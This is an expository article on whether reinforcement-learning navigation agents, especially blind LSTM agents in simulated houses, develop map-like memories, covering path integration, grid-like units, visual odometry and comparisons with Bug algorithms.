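# Map-like memories in navigation agents trained by reinforcement learning

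## Navigation agents, their memory and the meanings of "map"

A navigation agent is a program that moves a real or simulated body through space towards a goal. At each step it receives an observation, such as a camera image or a reading of how far it has just moved, and chooses a movement. Engineers have long given such programs an explicit map and a planner that searches the map for a route. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also trained agents that are little more than a general-purpose neural network, with no mapping component and no reward except for reaching goals. Some of these agents find their way through buildings they have never entered. When researchers examined the numbers that such agents carry from step to step, they found information about walls, open floor and past positions that no one had trained the networks to store. Whether this information amounts to a map depends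 partly on what "map" means, and the literature uses the word in at least five ways.

### Learning from reward

The agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward instead of instruction. Training consists of episodes, each an attempt at a task from start to stop. At step t the agent receives an observation o_t and takes an action a_t; the simulator then moves the agent's body and computes a reward r_t. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action, and training searches for one that maximizes the expected sum r_1 + γr_2 + γ²r_3 + …. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. At the common setting of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its value.

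Any claim that an agent worked out a layout unaided has to take its reward into account. In *DD-PPO*, Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019) rewarded their agent at every step for the number of metres by which it had shortened the remaining route to the goal, minus a small constant to discourage wasted steps. The agent also received a bonus at the end of a successful episode. The simulator measured the remaining route around the walls, which requires the floor plan. The agent never received the plan, but its reward, which was used only during training, depended on it.

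A single observation rarely shows the whole state of the world. An image of a corridor does not show which side rooms the agent has already searched, and two corridors may look alike. Researchers call such a task partially observable. An agent that acted only on its current observation would have to treat the two corridors the same way, even if it had reached them by different routes. To do better, it needs memory so that it can combine its current observation with earlier ones.

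Many of these agents learn with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO is a policy-gradient method, which means it adjusts the network's weights directly to make actions with good outcomes more probable. The program runs the current policy for a batch of steps and compares the reward that followed each action with the reward the network had predicted. The difference is the advantage, Â. The program then adjusts the weights to raise the average of min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)Â), where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its probability at the time of the batch. With ε = 0.2, an action that turned out better than predicted brings no further gain once it has become 20% more probable. This cap lets the program adjust the weights several times on one batch without ruining the policy. Schulman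 and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with the cap and −0.39 without it. The negative average was because of a very bad result on one task.

This algorithm does not refer to places or walls, so it favours storing a layout only to the extent that doing so helps to earn reward. Some researchers add an auxiliary loss, an extra training target such as the agent's position or the depth of the scene, which creates an additional and more direct pressure to store spatial facts.

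### Memory in the weights and memory in the hidden state

The usual memory is a recurrent network. It carries a list of numbers, the hidden state h, from each step to the next and updates it by a rule of the form

h_t = f(o_t, h_{t−1}).

The agent chooses its action from h_t, so anything it sensed earlier can affect its behaviour only through these numbers. In the two most common designs, the long short-term memory (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), the function f contains gates, which are learned factors between 0 and 1. An LSTM keeps an inner store c_t alongside its output and updates it as c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t, where ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The forget gate f_t determines how much of each old number is kept, and the input gate i_t determines how much of the new candidate g_t is added. Below, "hidden state" also includes c_t. None of the numbers has an assigned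 meaning, and no part of the list corresponds to a part of the building.

The function f also contains weights, the parameters that training sets, which stay fixed once training is over. The hidden state normally starts each episode empty and changes at every step. A network can therefore hold the layout of a building in either its weights or its hidden state, and the difference is easy to overlook because the agent's behaviour may look equally competent either way.

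*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that sense only their own motion. In a side experiment, one such agent was trained in a single house, with coordinates that stayed the same from episode to episode. It reached every goal in that house by nearly the shortest path, but reached none in a new house. Its weights had stored the layout of the training house, which was of no use in any other.

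Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, had already found the same divide in agents that navigate by sight. Their agents searched a maze for a goal. Each time they found it, they reappeared elsewhere in the maze and searched again, reaching the goal as often as they could within the episode. If an agent remembers anything useful from its first search, its later searches should be quicker. They generally were when the maze was fixed and the goal moved only between episodes. For agents trained on 1,000 mazes and tested on 100 unseen ones, Dhiman and colleagues found no evidence that later searches were quicker. I don't think the fixed-maze result shows that the hidden state held the whole layout. Because the maze never changed, the weights could hold the layout, and the hidden state needed to hold little more than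 the current goal's location.

Researchers usually address this by testing agents in buildings that were not used in training. Any information an agent has about the particular building must then be in its hidden state, because its weights were fixed before it entered. The weights still provide general expectations, such as that a corridor has walls on both sides.

Recurrent networks do not store positions easily. In *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Frivik and colleagues (2025) had a simulated robot wander past landmarks. At each step, the network received the landmarks' coordinates relative to the robot, a label for each landmark, and the robot's own motion. At the end, the network had to return all the labels, and all the coordinates relative to the robot's final position. LSTMs, GRUs and two newer designs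 recalled the labels well but misplaced the landmarks, especially the earliest ones. Unlike the labels, every stored coordinate has to change whenever the robot turns or moves. Yang and colleagues sharply reduced the errors by adding one multiplication to the update rule. An ordinary LSTM that does hold a layout has therefore learned something its design does not make easy.

### PointGoal navigation and its score

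Most of the experiments on map-like memory use one task, PointGoal navigation. The agent starts at a random spot in a building it has never seen and must reach a point given as coordinates, such as 5 m north and 10 m east of the start. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) set out the task and its scoring in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, on behalf of a working group that wanted comparable results. They required the agent to signal when it had arrived, so that it would get no credit for passing the goal by chance. They also asked researchers to report how much of the test building an agent had seen beforehand. In the simulated houses of the 2019 and 2023 experiments, the agent can move forward 0.25 m, turn 10° left or right, or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 0.2 m of the goal.

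The standard score is success weighted by path length, or SPL. For one episode,

SPL = S · d / max(d, l),

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, d is the length of the shortest possible route and l is the distance the agent travelled. Suppose that an agent follows two walls of a room, 6 m along one and 8 m along the other, when the diagonal of 10 m was open. It has travelled 14 m, and its SPL is 10/14, or 0.71. The maximum in the denominator keeps the score from exceeding 1 when an agent stops just short of the goal. Wijmans and colleagues print min there in their 2023 paper, evidently a slip, because that formula would give 1 to practically every successful route, however long.

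Researchers average SPL over many episodes. As Anderson and colleagues point out, an agent that succeeds half the time by the shortest routes therefore scores 0.5, and so does one that always succeeds by routes twice as long as necessary. Telling them apart requires the success rate as well. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) notes that turning on the spot does not lower SPL, and that scores from datasets with different route lengths are not comparable because shorter routes leave less room for error. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) adds that the shortest route is not always the fastest for a robot that has to slow down for tight corners. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) nonetheless still treats SPL as a key metric. Its limitations are tolerable for the study of memory, because cutting a detour out of a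 route directly raises the score.

### Five things called a map

The least an agent can store about its surroundings is a vector to the goal, which gives the goal's direction and straight-line distance. In PointGoal navigation this takes almost no memory, because an agent with a position sensor can subtract its own coordinates from the goal's. The vector is enough to reach the goal in an empty hall, but it contains no information about walls along the way.

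A remembered route contains more, because it records the sequence of movements or places that led from one point to another. An agent can repeat the route, and perhaps reverse it, but the route offers no shortcut for the 14 m walk along two walls and no alternative when a door is closed. A graph of places, which roboticists call a topological map, joins such routes together. Its nodes are places and its links are passages, so an agent can combine the first half of one trip with the second half of another and travel a route it has never walked as a whole. However, the graph contains only links that the agent has already used.

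An occupancy map is a top-down grid that marks each cell as free or blocked. It preserves distances and angles. If the cells in the middle of the room are correctly marked as free, a planner can find the 10 m diagonal even when the agent has only walked along the walls. That route is a shortcut in the strict sense, because it is shorter than any the agent has travelled and passes through space it has not crossed before. Dhiman and colleagues contrast two traditions in robotics, topological maps, which keep as little information as possible, and occupancy grids, which aim for metric accuracy.

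The most demanding sense of "map" comes from the study of animals. The psychologist Edward Tolman argued in 1948 that animals form an internal representation of their surroundings, a cognitive map, and use it to find suitable paths. An experiment Emil Menzel published in 1973 illustrates this behaviour. A person carried a chimpanzee around an enclosure and let it see where food was hidden. Once free, the chimpanzee took shorter routes to the food instead of retracing the person's steps. John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel defined the idea more strictly in 1978. As Wijmans and colleagues summarise their definition, an animal with a cognitive map can reach a desired goal from any starting place without being given that starting place, and the term also refers to a specific mechanism in the hippocampus, a brain region.

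The blind-agent paper uses "map" in a looser sense than this, for "a spatial representation of the environment that enables intelligent navigation behavior like taking shortcuts". This defines a map by its use and does not require a grid or any other particular format, so a graph of places with a few good guesses about open floor might qualify. Wijmans and colleagues say that their results do not cover all the properties that O'Keefe and Nadel required, and they make no claim about how the network stores its spatial information. One gap is that their agents receive their position relative to the start at every step, so they never have to work out where they are, which is a large part of what a cognitive map is for.

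The looser definition also has a drawback. An agent with only a vector to the goal can take a short route when nothing stands in the way, so a test of shortcuts has to rule out that explanation. But the definition gives experimenters something they can measure in a network whose memory is an unlabelled list of numbers.

### Robots with maps and networks without them

In a conventional robot, the meaning of "map" is clear. The software uses an explicit rotation and shift to convert each sensor reading into a common frame of reference, adds the result to a map, and estimates the robot's position within it. This procedure is called simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM). A separate planner then searches the map for a route. An engineer can print the map and compare it with the building. Such a system needs a good deal of hand-tuning for each environment and sensor, and it depends on the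 quality of its map.

Map-free networks go from observations to actions without any of these stages, and for a time they looked like the weaker approach. In 2018 Anderson and colleagues judged that existing systems could not handle PointGoal navigation in cluttered, unexplored buildings, and they expected an SPL of 0.5 to be a good result. In early comparisons, the conventional pipeline outperformed learned agents trained for 5 million steps but did worse than those trained for 75 million. In 2019 Wijmans and colleagues trained agents for 2.5 billion steps. Their best agent, an LSTM with a depth camera and a position sensor, reached an SPL of 0.969 on the validation houses and 0.948 on the test set. An agent with a colour camera but no position sensor reached only 0.15, so the success depended heavily on the position sensor.

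At the time, they supposed that the agent had learned the regularities of real floor plans, which would be stored in its weights, rather than built a map. As an admittedly imperfect check, they trained an agent with only the position sensor. It handled short trips, but on routes of 20 to 25 m its SPL was about 0.3, compared with 0.95 with the depth camera. Regularities might therefore explain the success on short trips, and the camera most of the success on longer ones. The 2023 paper proposed instead that map-free agents build implicit maps in their hidden states. It tested this on the blind agent because a camera could not explain that agent's success.

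Good navigation alone is not enough to decide between these accounts. *Remember Where You Walk* (Magnus, Bohlinger and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to explore mazes with several kinds of memory, including an LSTM and a grid of memory cells indexed by the robot's position. All versions covered a similar share of the maze, between 65% and 83%. An auxiliary loss also trained every version to reconstruct the walls, but the reconstruction error fell substantially during an episode only with the position-indexed grid, from 0.33 to 0.1. Robots with other memories explored more reactively and sometimes circled the same walls. An LSTM that discards the layout when exploring a maze may still keep it when the task is to reach a point, so researchers have to examine the memory itself to find out.

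## Tracking position from self-motion

An agent needs a running estimate of its position to remember a layout with distances and angles. Suppose it touches a wall on its tenth step and touches something again on its two-hundredth. To tell that both contacts were with the same wall, it has to know where it stood each time, in the same coordinates. In an unfamiliar building, it can estimate its position by path integration, also called dead reckoning, which means adding up its own movements from the start of the episode.

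### Adding up steps

At each step the agent needs its egomotion, which consists of a turn Δθ_t and a displacement d_t. The displacement is relative to the agent's own body: so many metres forward, so many to the side. The agent adds the turn to its old heading, rotates the displacement into the frame of the starting point, and adds the result to its old position:

θ_t = θ_{t−1} + Δθ_t

p_t = p_{t−1} + R(θ_t) d_t

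Here R(θ) is a rotation by the angle θ. A forward step of f metres moves the agent f cos θ metres along its starting direction and f sin θ metres to the left of it. An agent that turns left 90° and then steps forward 0.25 m ends up 0.25 m to the left of its starting point and no further ahead.

An agent can also track the goal relative to its own body, updating the goal's coordinates by g_t = R(−Δθ_t) g_{t−1} − d_t. This takes the same amount of computation for a single goal but far more for a whole layout, because the agent must update the coordinates of every remembered place at every step, as in the landmark experiment by Yang and colleagues. In a frame fixed at the starting point, the walls keep their coordinates and only the agent's position and heading change.

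Both versions accumulate errors. If the agent overestimates one step by 5 cm, all its later positions are off by the same 5 cm. An error in heading does more damage because it rotates the rest of the estimated path. If the agent's heading estimate is wrong by 5° and it then walks 10 m in a straight line, its estimated position is off by 2 · 10 · sin(2.5°) = 0.87 m, more than four times the 0.2 m within which a PointGoal agent has to stop. To stay within 0.2 m over the same distance, it would need to know its heading to within about 1.1°. Turning errors of half a degree add up to a 5° heading error after ten turns if they are all in the same direction, or after about a hundred if they are random and partly cancel.

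Collisions cause a different kind of error, because an agent that tries to step forward into a wall may not move at all. If it still adds the intended 0.25 m to its position estimate, this one mistake puts the estimate outside the 0.2 m radius. The agent therefore has to sense how far it actually moved, or correct its estimate later by recognising something whose position it knows.

### Given by a sensor, taught with labels, or learned from reward

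An agent's information about its position can come from very different sources. In standard PointGoal navigation, the simulator computes the agent's exact position and heading relative to the start and passes them to the network at every step. The literature calls this idealised sensor "GPS+Compass". The blind agent that Wijmans and colleagues studied in 2023 receives its position this way. If a decoder recovers the current position from such an agent's hidden state, this shows only that the network retained one of its inputs. Information about earlier positions or walls is more interesting because the sensor does not supply it.

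A network can also learn to estimate its position from labelled examples. During training, a program compares the network's estimate with the true position and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. In tests, the network receives only egomotion or images. Success shows that a recurrent network can path-integrate, but not that it would learn to do so in order to reach goals.

An agent trained by reward alone gets neither the sensor nor the labels. It learns to estimate its position only if doing so helps it earn reward. The reward may depend on the agent's true position, but the network never receives that position as a training target.

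### Networks taught to path-integrate

Much of the work with labels came from neuroscience. The hippocampus contains place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at one or a few particular locations. The neighbouring entorhinal cortex contains grid cells, each of which fires at many locations that together form a triangular lattice across the floor. Many neuroscientists think that grid cells are used for path integration, so an obvious experiment is to train an artificial network to path-integrate and see whether similar units appear.

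Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained a recurrent network of 100 units to output a simulated animal's x and y coordinates from its speed and direction at each step. The trained network followed the true path closely. When Cueva and Wei plotted each unit's average activity against the animal's location, they found that some units were active at several spots on a regular lattice. Others were active along one wall, in parallel bands, or in irregular patches. They do not report how many units were grid-like. The lattices had fewer repeats than those of real grid cells, and their form depended on the arena. In a square arena they were rectangular, whereas grid cells in rats usually form triangular lattices even in square boxes.

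Cueva and Wei saw these patterns in a network trained on path integration only when they added noise to its units and set the speed input to zero for much of the time, so that it had to hold a position despite the noise. They also had to penalise high activity, to represent the energy that neurons use.

The same network learned to limit drift. Its squared error grew at a roughly constant rate while the simulated animal was in the open, and fell after the animal met a wall. The network had no touch input, so its only cue was the change in the pattern of directions near the edge of the arena, where the animal never steered through a wall. Although Cueva and Wei had trained the network on paths of 500 steps, its error remained stable on paths at least 10,000 times as long. It must have used some information about where the walls were. But each network had been trained in a single arena, so that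 information could be stored in its weights, as it was in the blind agent trained in a single house.

Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, used a different target. They simulated a set of place cells, each with a randomly chosen centre μ_i in a square arena of 2.2 m by 2.2 m. The activity of cell i at location x was

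c_i = exp(−|x − μ_i|² / 2σ²) / Σ_j exp(−|x − μ_j|² / 2σ²),

which is highest when the animal is near the cell's centre. A similar set of simulated cells represented the animal's heading. An LSTM with 128 units received the starting position and then only the animal's speed and turning. From these it had to predict the activity of all the simulated cells at every step, by way of an intermediate layer of 512 units. After 15 seconds of movement, the position read from its predictions was off by 16 cm on average, compared with 91 cm before training.

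Of the 512 units in the intermediate layer, 129 (25.2%) had significantly hexagonal activity patterns. Banino and colleagues retrained the network 100 times and found an average of 23%. The spacing of the patterns clustered around 47, 70 and 106 cm, and the ratio between neighbouring clusters, about 1.5, was within the range reported for rodents. As in Cueva and Wei's experiment, grid-like units appeared only with further constraints, here mainly dropout, which randomly switched off half of the intermediate layer's units at each training step.

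Banino and colleagues then built the network into an agent that searched for goals and learned its movements by reinforcement learning. The path-integration part still learned from labels. It received noisy velocities and, on about 5% of steps, a guess at the place-cell activity from a vision module, also trained on labels. These guesses let the agent correct its drift, and its average error after 15 seconds was 12 cm. A second LSTM chose the movements. It received the current activity of the intermediate layer and the activity recorded when the agent had last reached the goal. When the researchers replaced the recorded activity with that of another spot, the agent went straight there and circled, so the second LSTM was clearly using the position code. It also used the code to take shortcuts through newly opened doors. But because the agent had learned to represent position from labels, the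 experiment cannot show that an agent would develop such a code from reward.

### The dispute over grid-like units

The grid-like units attracted more attention than the networks' accuracy, because they suggested that the need to path-integrate might explain why brains have grid cells. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) argued in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* that the units come mainly from the programmer's choices. They trained more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, activation functions, training methods and targets. Most learned to track position with an error below 10 cm, but few developed grid cells, even under a lenient test that required only one unit with a high enough score for hexagonal regularity.

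Whether grid cells appeared depended mostly on the training target. Networks that had to report x and y coordinates, or an angle and a distance, developed no grid cells in these experiments, and neither did networks whose targets were simple bumps of place-cell activity. Lattices appeared when each bump had a surrounding ring in which the target fell below its background level. Real place cells have no such ring, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, and they differ from one another in the size and number of the areas where they fire.

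Mathematical models of pattern formation suggest why the ring matters. A simple bump has its strongest spatial frequency at zero, so it favours no particular spacing. Adding a suitable ring moves the strongest frequency above zero, which favours activity that repeats at the corresponding distance. The programmer therefore sets the lattice spacing by choosing the bump's width, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that the spacing did grow with that width. Almost all their grid-forming networks had one typical spacing, whereas the brain has several.

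The result was also fragile. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 1,086 networks with a slightly different formula for the ring, using settings for which theory predicted lattices. Only one scored better than the networks with the original formula, and two reruns of that network with different random starting weights did not. They also cite an earlier critique that found the hexagonal patterns in Banino's network indistinguishable from smoothed noise.

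These findings do not fully refute those of Cueva and Wei, whose network reported x and y coordinates and still developed lattices. Schaeffer and colleagues varied dropout and a penalty on large weights, but their summary of the search does not list the injected noise or the penalty on activity that Cueva and Wei had found essential, so both results may be correct. Even so, they support the broader objection, because grid-like units appear under particular additional constraints and not from path integration alone.

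Later work has tried to identify the right constraint. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) proposes a rule for how velocity enters the network, under which a small movement of the animal must change the network's internal position code in proportion to the distance moved, whatever the direction. With this rule, hexagonal patterns emerged in several types of recurrent network, and the experiments indicated that the rule was crucial. It is a more principled condition than a ring around a bump, but the programmer still has to impose it. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) questioned a theory meant to explain grid-like units in general, and concluded that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from the units in trained networks.

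Thousands of networks tracked their position accurately without any grid-like units, so a navigation agent that lacks such units may still encode its position. To find out whether it does, researchers have to decode position from the whole hidden state instead of looking for units with a familiar pattern.

### Navigating without a position sensor

The networks above moved through small, empty arenas along paths that a program had chosen. An agent in a house has to choose its own path, and if its position estimate is wrong, it will stop in the wrong place. Datta, Maksymets and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents*, removed the position sensor from PointGoal agents with depth cameras. The agents received the goal's coordinates only at the start and had to keep track of them from then on.

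Datta and colleagues solved this with visual odometry, which estimates a camera's own motion by comparing successive images. A convolutional network received two depth images and predicted how far the camera had moved and turned between them. They trained it on 72,000 image pairs from 72 simulated scenes, with the true movement as the label. They then froze this network and trained a separate LSTM policy by reinforcement learning. To add up the movements, a fixed formula written by the programmers turned each step's prediction into a transformation matrix and applied it to the goal's coordinates, much as in the update of g_t above.

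The table compares this agent with others in buildings that none of them saw in training. "Exact actions" means that turns and unobstructed steps always have the intended size. "Noisy actions" adds errors modelled on measurements of a real robot. The noisy figures are for agents retrained under noise, where retraining applied.

| Source of position in the experiments by Datta and colleagues | Success, exact actions | SPL, exact actions | Average distance from goal at the end, exact actions | Success, noisy actions |
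|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, trained by reward alone | 9.9% | 0.10 | 1.57 m | 2.8% |
| Sum of intended movements | 31.1% | 0.30 | 1.05 m | 2.3% |
| Learned visual odometry | 53.5% | 0.51 | 0.96 m | 6.0% |
| Conventional SLAM pipeline | 70.8% | 0.48 | 1.18 m | 70.0% |
| Perfect position sensor | 94.8% | 0.87 | 0.39 m | 92.4% |

With exact actions, the agent that summed its intended movements misjudged its position only when it hit something, yet it failed in more than two-thirds of the episodes. Visual odometry helped because the agent could tell from the images when a collision had cut a step short.

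The agent trained by reward alone is the most relevant to what agents learn unaided. It ended its episodes only 1.57 m from the goal on average, even though its success rate makes it look like a complete failure. Its only guide to the goal was the coordinates it received at the start, so it probably needed some estimate of its own displacement to come that close. It apparently learned from reward to path-integrate, but far too roughly to stop within 0.2 m of the goal. More training might have improved the estimate. Datta and colleagues trained their policies for at most 60 million steps, about 2% of the 2.5 billion that Wijmans and colleagues had used in 2019.

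Datta and colleagues also trained two versions of the agent without a sensor using an auxiliary loss. One had to predict the goal's current coordinates from its hidden state, which requires a running total of its movements. This raised its success rate from 9.9% with reward alone to 19.2%. The other had to predict only its most recent movement, which did not help, and it succeeded in 9.0% of episodes. Both versions did worse than the agent with a separate odometry module, which suggests that teaching an LSTM to measure and add up its movements is harder than doing the addition for it.

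Noise almost eliminated visual odometry's advantage in success rate. Agents without a perfect sensor now made an error at every step and had no way to correct it. The conventional pipeline performed much better. Datta and colleagues attribute its combination of high success and long routes to its hand-written planner, which occasionally takes random actions to get unstuck. Those actions can explain the long routes, but stopping within 0.2 m of the goal in 70% of episodes requires a good position estimate. The pipeline estimates its position against a map that it builds along the way, so it does not have to rely on adding up separate motion estimates.

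Zhao and colleagues improved visual odometry considerably in 2021. Following Datta and colleagues, they trained the navigation policy with a perfect position sensor and then replaced the sensor with an odometry module. The module took the agent's latest action into account. They also obtained additional training examples by reversing turns, since a left turn seen in reverse order is a right turn. In *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?*, Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues (2022) report that this method achieved a success rate of 71.7% and an SPL of 0.53 on a benchmark with noisy cameras and movements, and later 78% and 0.59 on the benchmark's 2021 edition. They also credit the method with showing that agents without an explicit map could outperform learned systems that build one.

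Partsey and colleagues first tested how much of the remaining failure came from errors in estimating position. They gave an LSTM policy a perfect position sensor but left the noise in its depth camera and movements. It succeeded in 99.8% of episodes with an SPL of 0.80. A planner given the true floor plan reached an SPL of only 0.84 under the same noise, so almost all of the difficulty was in working out the agent's position.

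They then worked on the odometry module, starting with a basic version that was trained on 500,000 labelled image pairs and gave a success rate of 64%. Giving the module the agent's last action as an additional input raised this to 72%. They added mirror images of the training scenes, which still show plausible houses, and reversed the order of images for turns. During navigation, the module also made predictions for the mirrored and reversed images and averaged the results, which brought the success rate to 77%. A larger network and 5 million image pairs raised it to 96%. On the 2021 benchmark, the agent reached 94% and an SPL of 0.74.

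These figures are not directly comparable with those of Datta and colleagues. Partsey's agents succeeded if they stopped within 0.36 m of the goal instead of 0.2 m. They also turned in steps of 30° instead of 10°, and their simulator did not let them slide along walls. The improvement from 64% to 96% is still large, and it came entirely from the odometry module, because the policy stayed the same.

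The module did not transfer well. When Partsey and colleagues moved the agent to a different collection of scanned buildings, its success rate fell to 79%, compared with 94% for the same policy with a perfect sensor. In nine trials on a real robot, without adapting the system, the robot covered 92% of the distance to the goal on average but stopped close enough to it in only one trial.

The title of their paper asks whether mapping is necessary. Explicit maps appear to be unnecessary, at least in simulated houses with routes of this length, because the agent navigated well without one. The result is much weaker evidence against implicit maps. Partsey and colleagues distinguish a map that engineers design from spatial understanding that may emerge in a trained network, but they did not examine the hidden state of their policy. The policy was the same kind of LSTM as in the 2019 agent, so it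 may well have remembered walls and open floor. The odometry module learned from true movements recorded in the simulator rather than from reward, and a fixed formula combined its estimates into a running position.

Partsey and colleagues also leave open whether mapping helps an agent indirectly, by keeping its position estimate accurate on long routes. Cueva and Wei's network is a small example of this, since it used its knowledge of the walls to reduce its drift. In an unfamiliar building, an agent would first have to learn where the walls are, which requires a reasonably good estimate of its own position. Conventional SLAM systems estimate the map and the position together. The perfect sensor removes this difficulty from the experiments on blind agents, so researchers can study how a network remembers walls separately from how it tracks its position.

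## How an agent without sight detects and remembers walls

The blind agent of 2023 always has a perfect reading of its position, but it has no camera, touch sensor or other sensor that detects walls, so it can locate them only by trying to move. Wijmans and colleagues chose this design so that landmarks, smells and other cues that animals use could not explain how the agent finds its way.

### Inputs, network and training

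At each step, the network receives the goal's coordinates and the agent's current position and heading, all relative to the start, along with the agent's previous action. It also receives the distance to the goal, capped at 0.5 m, because agents without this reading did not learn to stop reliably. The simulator supplies the position and heading without error, so the agent never has to learn path integration.

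No part of the network has a spatial structure. It converts each of these five inputs into 32 numbers and passes the resulting 160 to an LSTM with three layers of 512 units. Each layer carries an output h and an inner store c, so the hidden state has 2 · 3 · 512 = 3,072 numbers. A final layer turns the LSTM's output into a probability for each of the four actions: forward, left, right and stop.

The agent trained with PPO for about 2 billion steps in 483 scanned scenes, 411 from the Gibson collection and 72 from the Matterport3D collection. The reward was the same kind as in 2019. Wijmans and colleagues then tested the agent on 1,008 episodes in 18 Matterport3D scenes that it had never entered. In each episode, the shortest route to the goal was between 1.2 and 30 m long and at least 10% longer than the straight line.

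The agent reached 95.1% of the goals, with an SPL of 0.629. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives an average efficiency of about 0.66 on successful episodes, so a typical successful path was roughly 50% longer than the shortest one.

| Agent or rule | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that turns towards the goal and walks, 2019 | 12% | 0.12 |
| Blind agent after 75 million steps of training, 2019 | 35% | 0.25 |
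| Bug algorithm told which way to turn, 2023 | 100% | 0.46 |
| Blind agent after about 2 billion steps of training, 2023 | 95.1% | 0.629 |
| Agent with a depth camera, as reported in 2023 | 94.0% | 0.83 |

The two results from 2019 come from *Habitat* (2019), the paper that introduced the simulator used in all these experiments. Wijmans and colleagues took their test episodes from the same paper. The simple rule's low score confirms that few of these goals lie at the end of a clear path. The 2023 blind agent had more than 25 times as much training as the 2019 one and used a three-layer LSTM instead of a GRU. It was also allowed 2,000 steps per episode instead of 500, which may matter a great deal to an agent that must feel its way around obstacles. Wijmans and colleagues do not separate the effects of these changes.

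The agent with the depth camera was trained in a larger collection of buildings. It succeeded about as often as the blind agent but took considerably shorter routes.

### Comparison with a hand-written rule

Bug algorithms are simple navigation rules for a robot that can sense its position and feel obstacles but has no map. *A Comparative Study of Bug Algorithms for Robot Navigation* (McGuire, de Croon and Tuyls, 2018) traces them to work by Vladimir Lumelsky and Alexander Stepanov in the 1980s. In the simplest version, the robot moves towards the goal, follows the edge of any obstacle it hits, and leaves the edge as soon as the direction to the goal is free, but in some layouts it never reaches the goal.

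A later version, Bug2, avoids such failures by remembering a little more. It works as follows:

1. The robot draws an imaginary straight line from the start to the goal and walks along it.
2. When it hits an obstacle, it records the place, known as the hit-point, and follows the obstacle's edge.
3. When it meets the line again at a place closer to the goal than the hit-point, it leaves the edge and continues along the line.

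According to McGuire and colleagues, the robot's path is at most as long as the straight-line distance to the goal plus the perimeters of the obstacles. If the goal is 10 m away and the only obstacle in between has a perimeter of 16 m, the robot travels at most 26 m.

The length of the robot's path can depend heavily on whether it turns left or right at an obstacle. One direction may lead to a doorway after a metre, while the other leads around the whole room. Some Bug algorithms choose by the angle at which the robot hit the wall, and others alternate, but McGuire and colleagues show layouts in which each policy produces a long detour. Wijmans and colleagues gave their Bug algorithm an oracle that always supplied the better direction, but its SPL was still only 0.46.

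The blind agent's 95.1% success rate is weak evidence of a map-like memory, since the Bug algorithm succeeds 100% of the time. With exact positions and enough time, a robot can reach its goals while remembering little more than a line and a point. The blind agent's higher SPL is harder to explain without such a memory. The Bug already had the best direction at every obstacle, so the blind agent must have saved distance in other ways, perhaps by leaving walls sooner or by heading for places where houses usually have a doorway. General expectations about houses are stored in the weights, though, so shorter routes do not by themselves imply that the hidden state contains the layout of the particular house.

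Wijmans and colleagues treat the Bug with the oracle as an upper bound on what such rules can achieve. The bound holds only for the version they implemented, because Bug algorithms also differ in when they leave a wall. The comparison does not cover robots with imperfect sensors, because Wijmans and colleagues did not test their agent with noise. McGuire and colleagues found that several kinds of sensor noise, especially drift in the position estimate, made Bug algorithms perform worse.

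### When wall-following disappears

The blind agent spends most of an episode near a wall, even though its reward favours short routes and the shortest route across a room seldom runs along the edge. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that the agent does this because it can perceive obstacles only by bumping into them and does not know the building.

They tested the second reason with the single-house agents mentioned earlier, each of which could navigate only in the house it had learned. They trained one agent in each of three houses, with coordinates fixed to the house instead of to the start of each episode. These agents averaged an SPL of 0.99 during training and did not follow walls.

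This result depends on the fixed coordinates. When the origin never moves, a reading of (12, 3) always refers to the same spot in the same house, and training can set the weights to produce the best movement from there. In the main experiment, the origin is wherever the agent starts, so the same reading may refer to the middle of a corridor in one episode and a spot beside a kitchen wall in the next. Even if such an agent spent all its episodes in one house, it would first have to find out where in the house it was. The fixed-coordinate experiment changed both the number of houses and the coordinates, so it does not separate their effects, but it shows that blindness alone does not lead to wall-following.

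There is less direct evidence that agents follow walls because they cannot see them. *Habitat* (2019) shows example paths in which blind agents collide with obstacles and follow walls, while agents with depth cameras take the most efficient routes. These paths fit the suggestion, but they are only a few examples, not a measurement.

### Detecting a collision from position readings

An agent that follows a wall by touch has to notice when it makes contact. The blind agent receives no collision signal, so it has to infer contact from a forward step that moved it less than it should have.

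Suppose the agent is at (4.00, 2.00), faces along the first axis, and moves forward. If nothing is in the way, its next position reading is (4.25, 2.00). If a wall stops it completely, the reading remains (4.00, 2.00). The simulator can also let the agent slide along obstacles. In that case, an agent already touching a wall at 30° to its path slides 0.22 m along the wall and ends up at (4.19, 2.11). Pham, Luong and Le (2026) explain in *Successful but Unsafe* that the simulator compares the square of the distance moved with the square of the distance intended, and reports a collision if the first is smaller by more than a tiny margin. For the slide, these squares are 0.047 and 0.0625, so both the slide and the full stop count as collisions.

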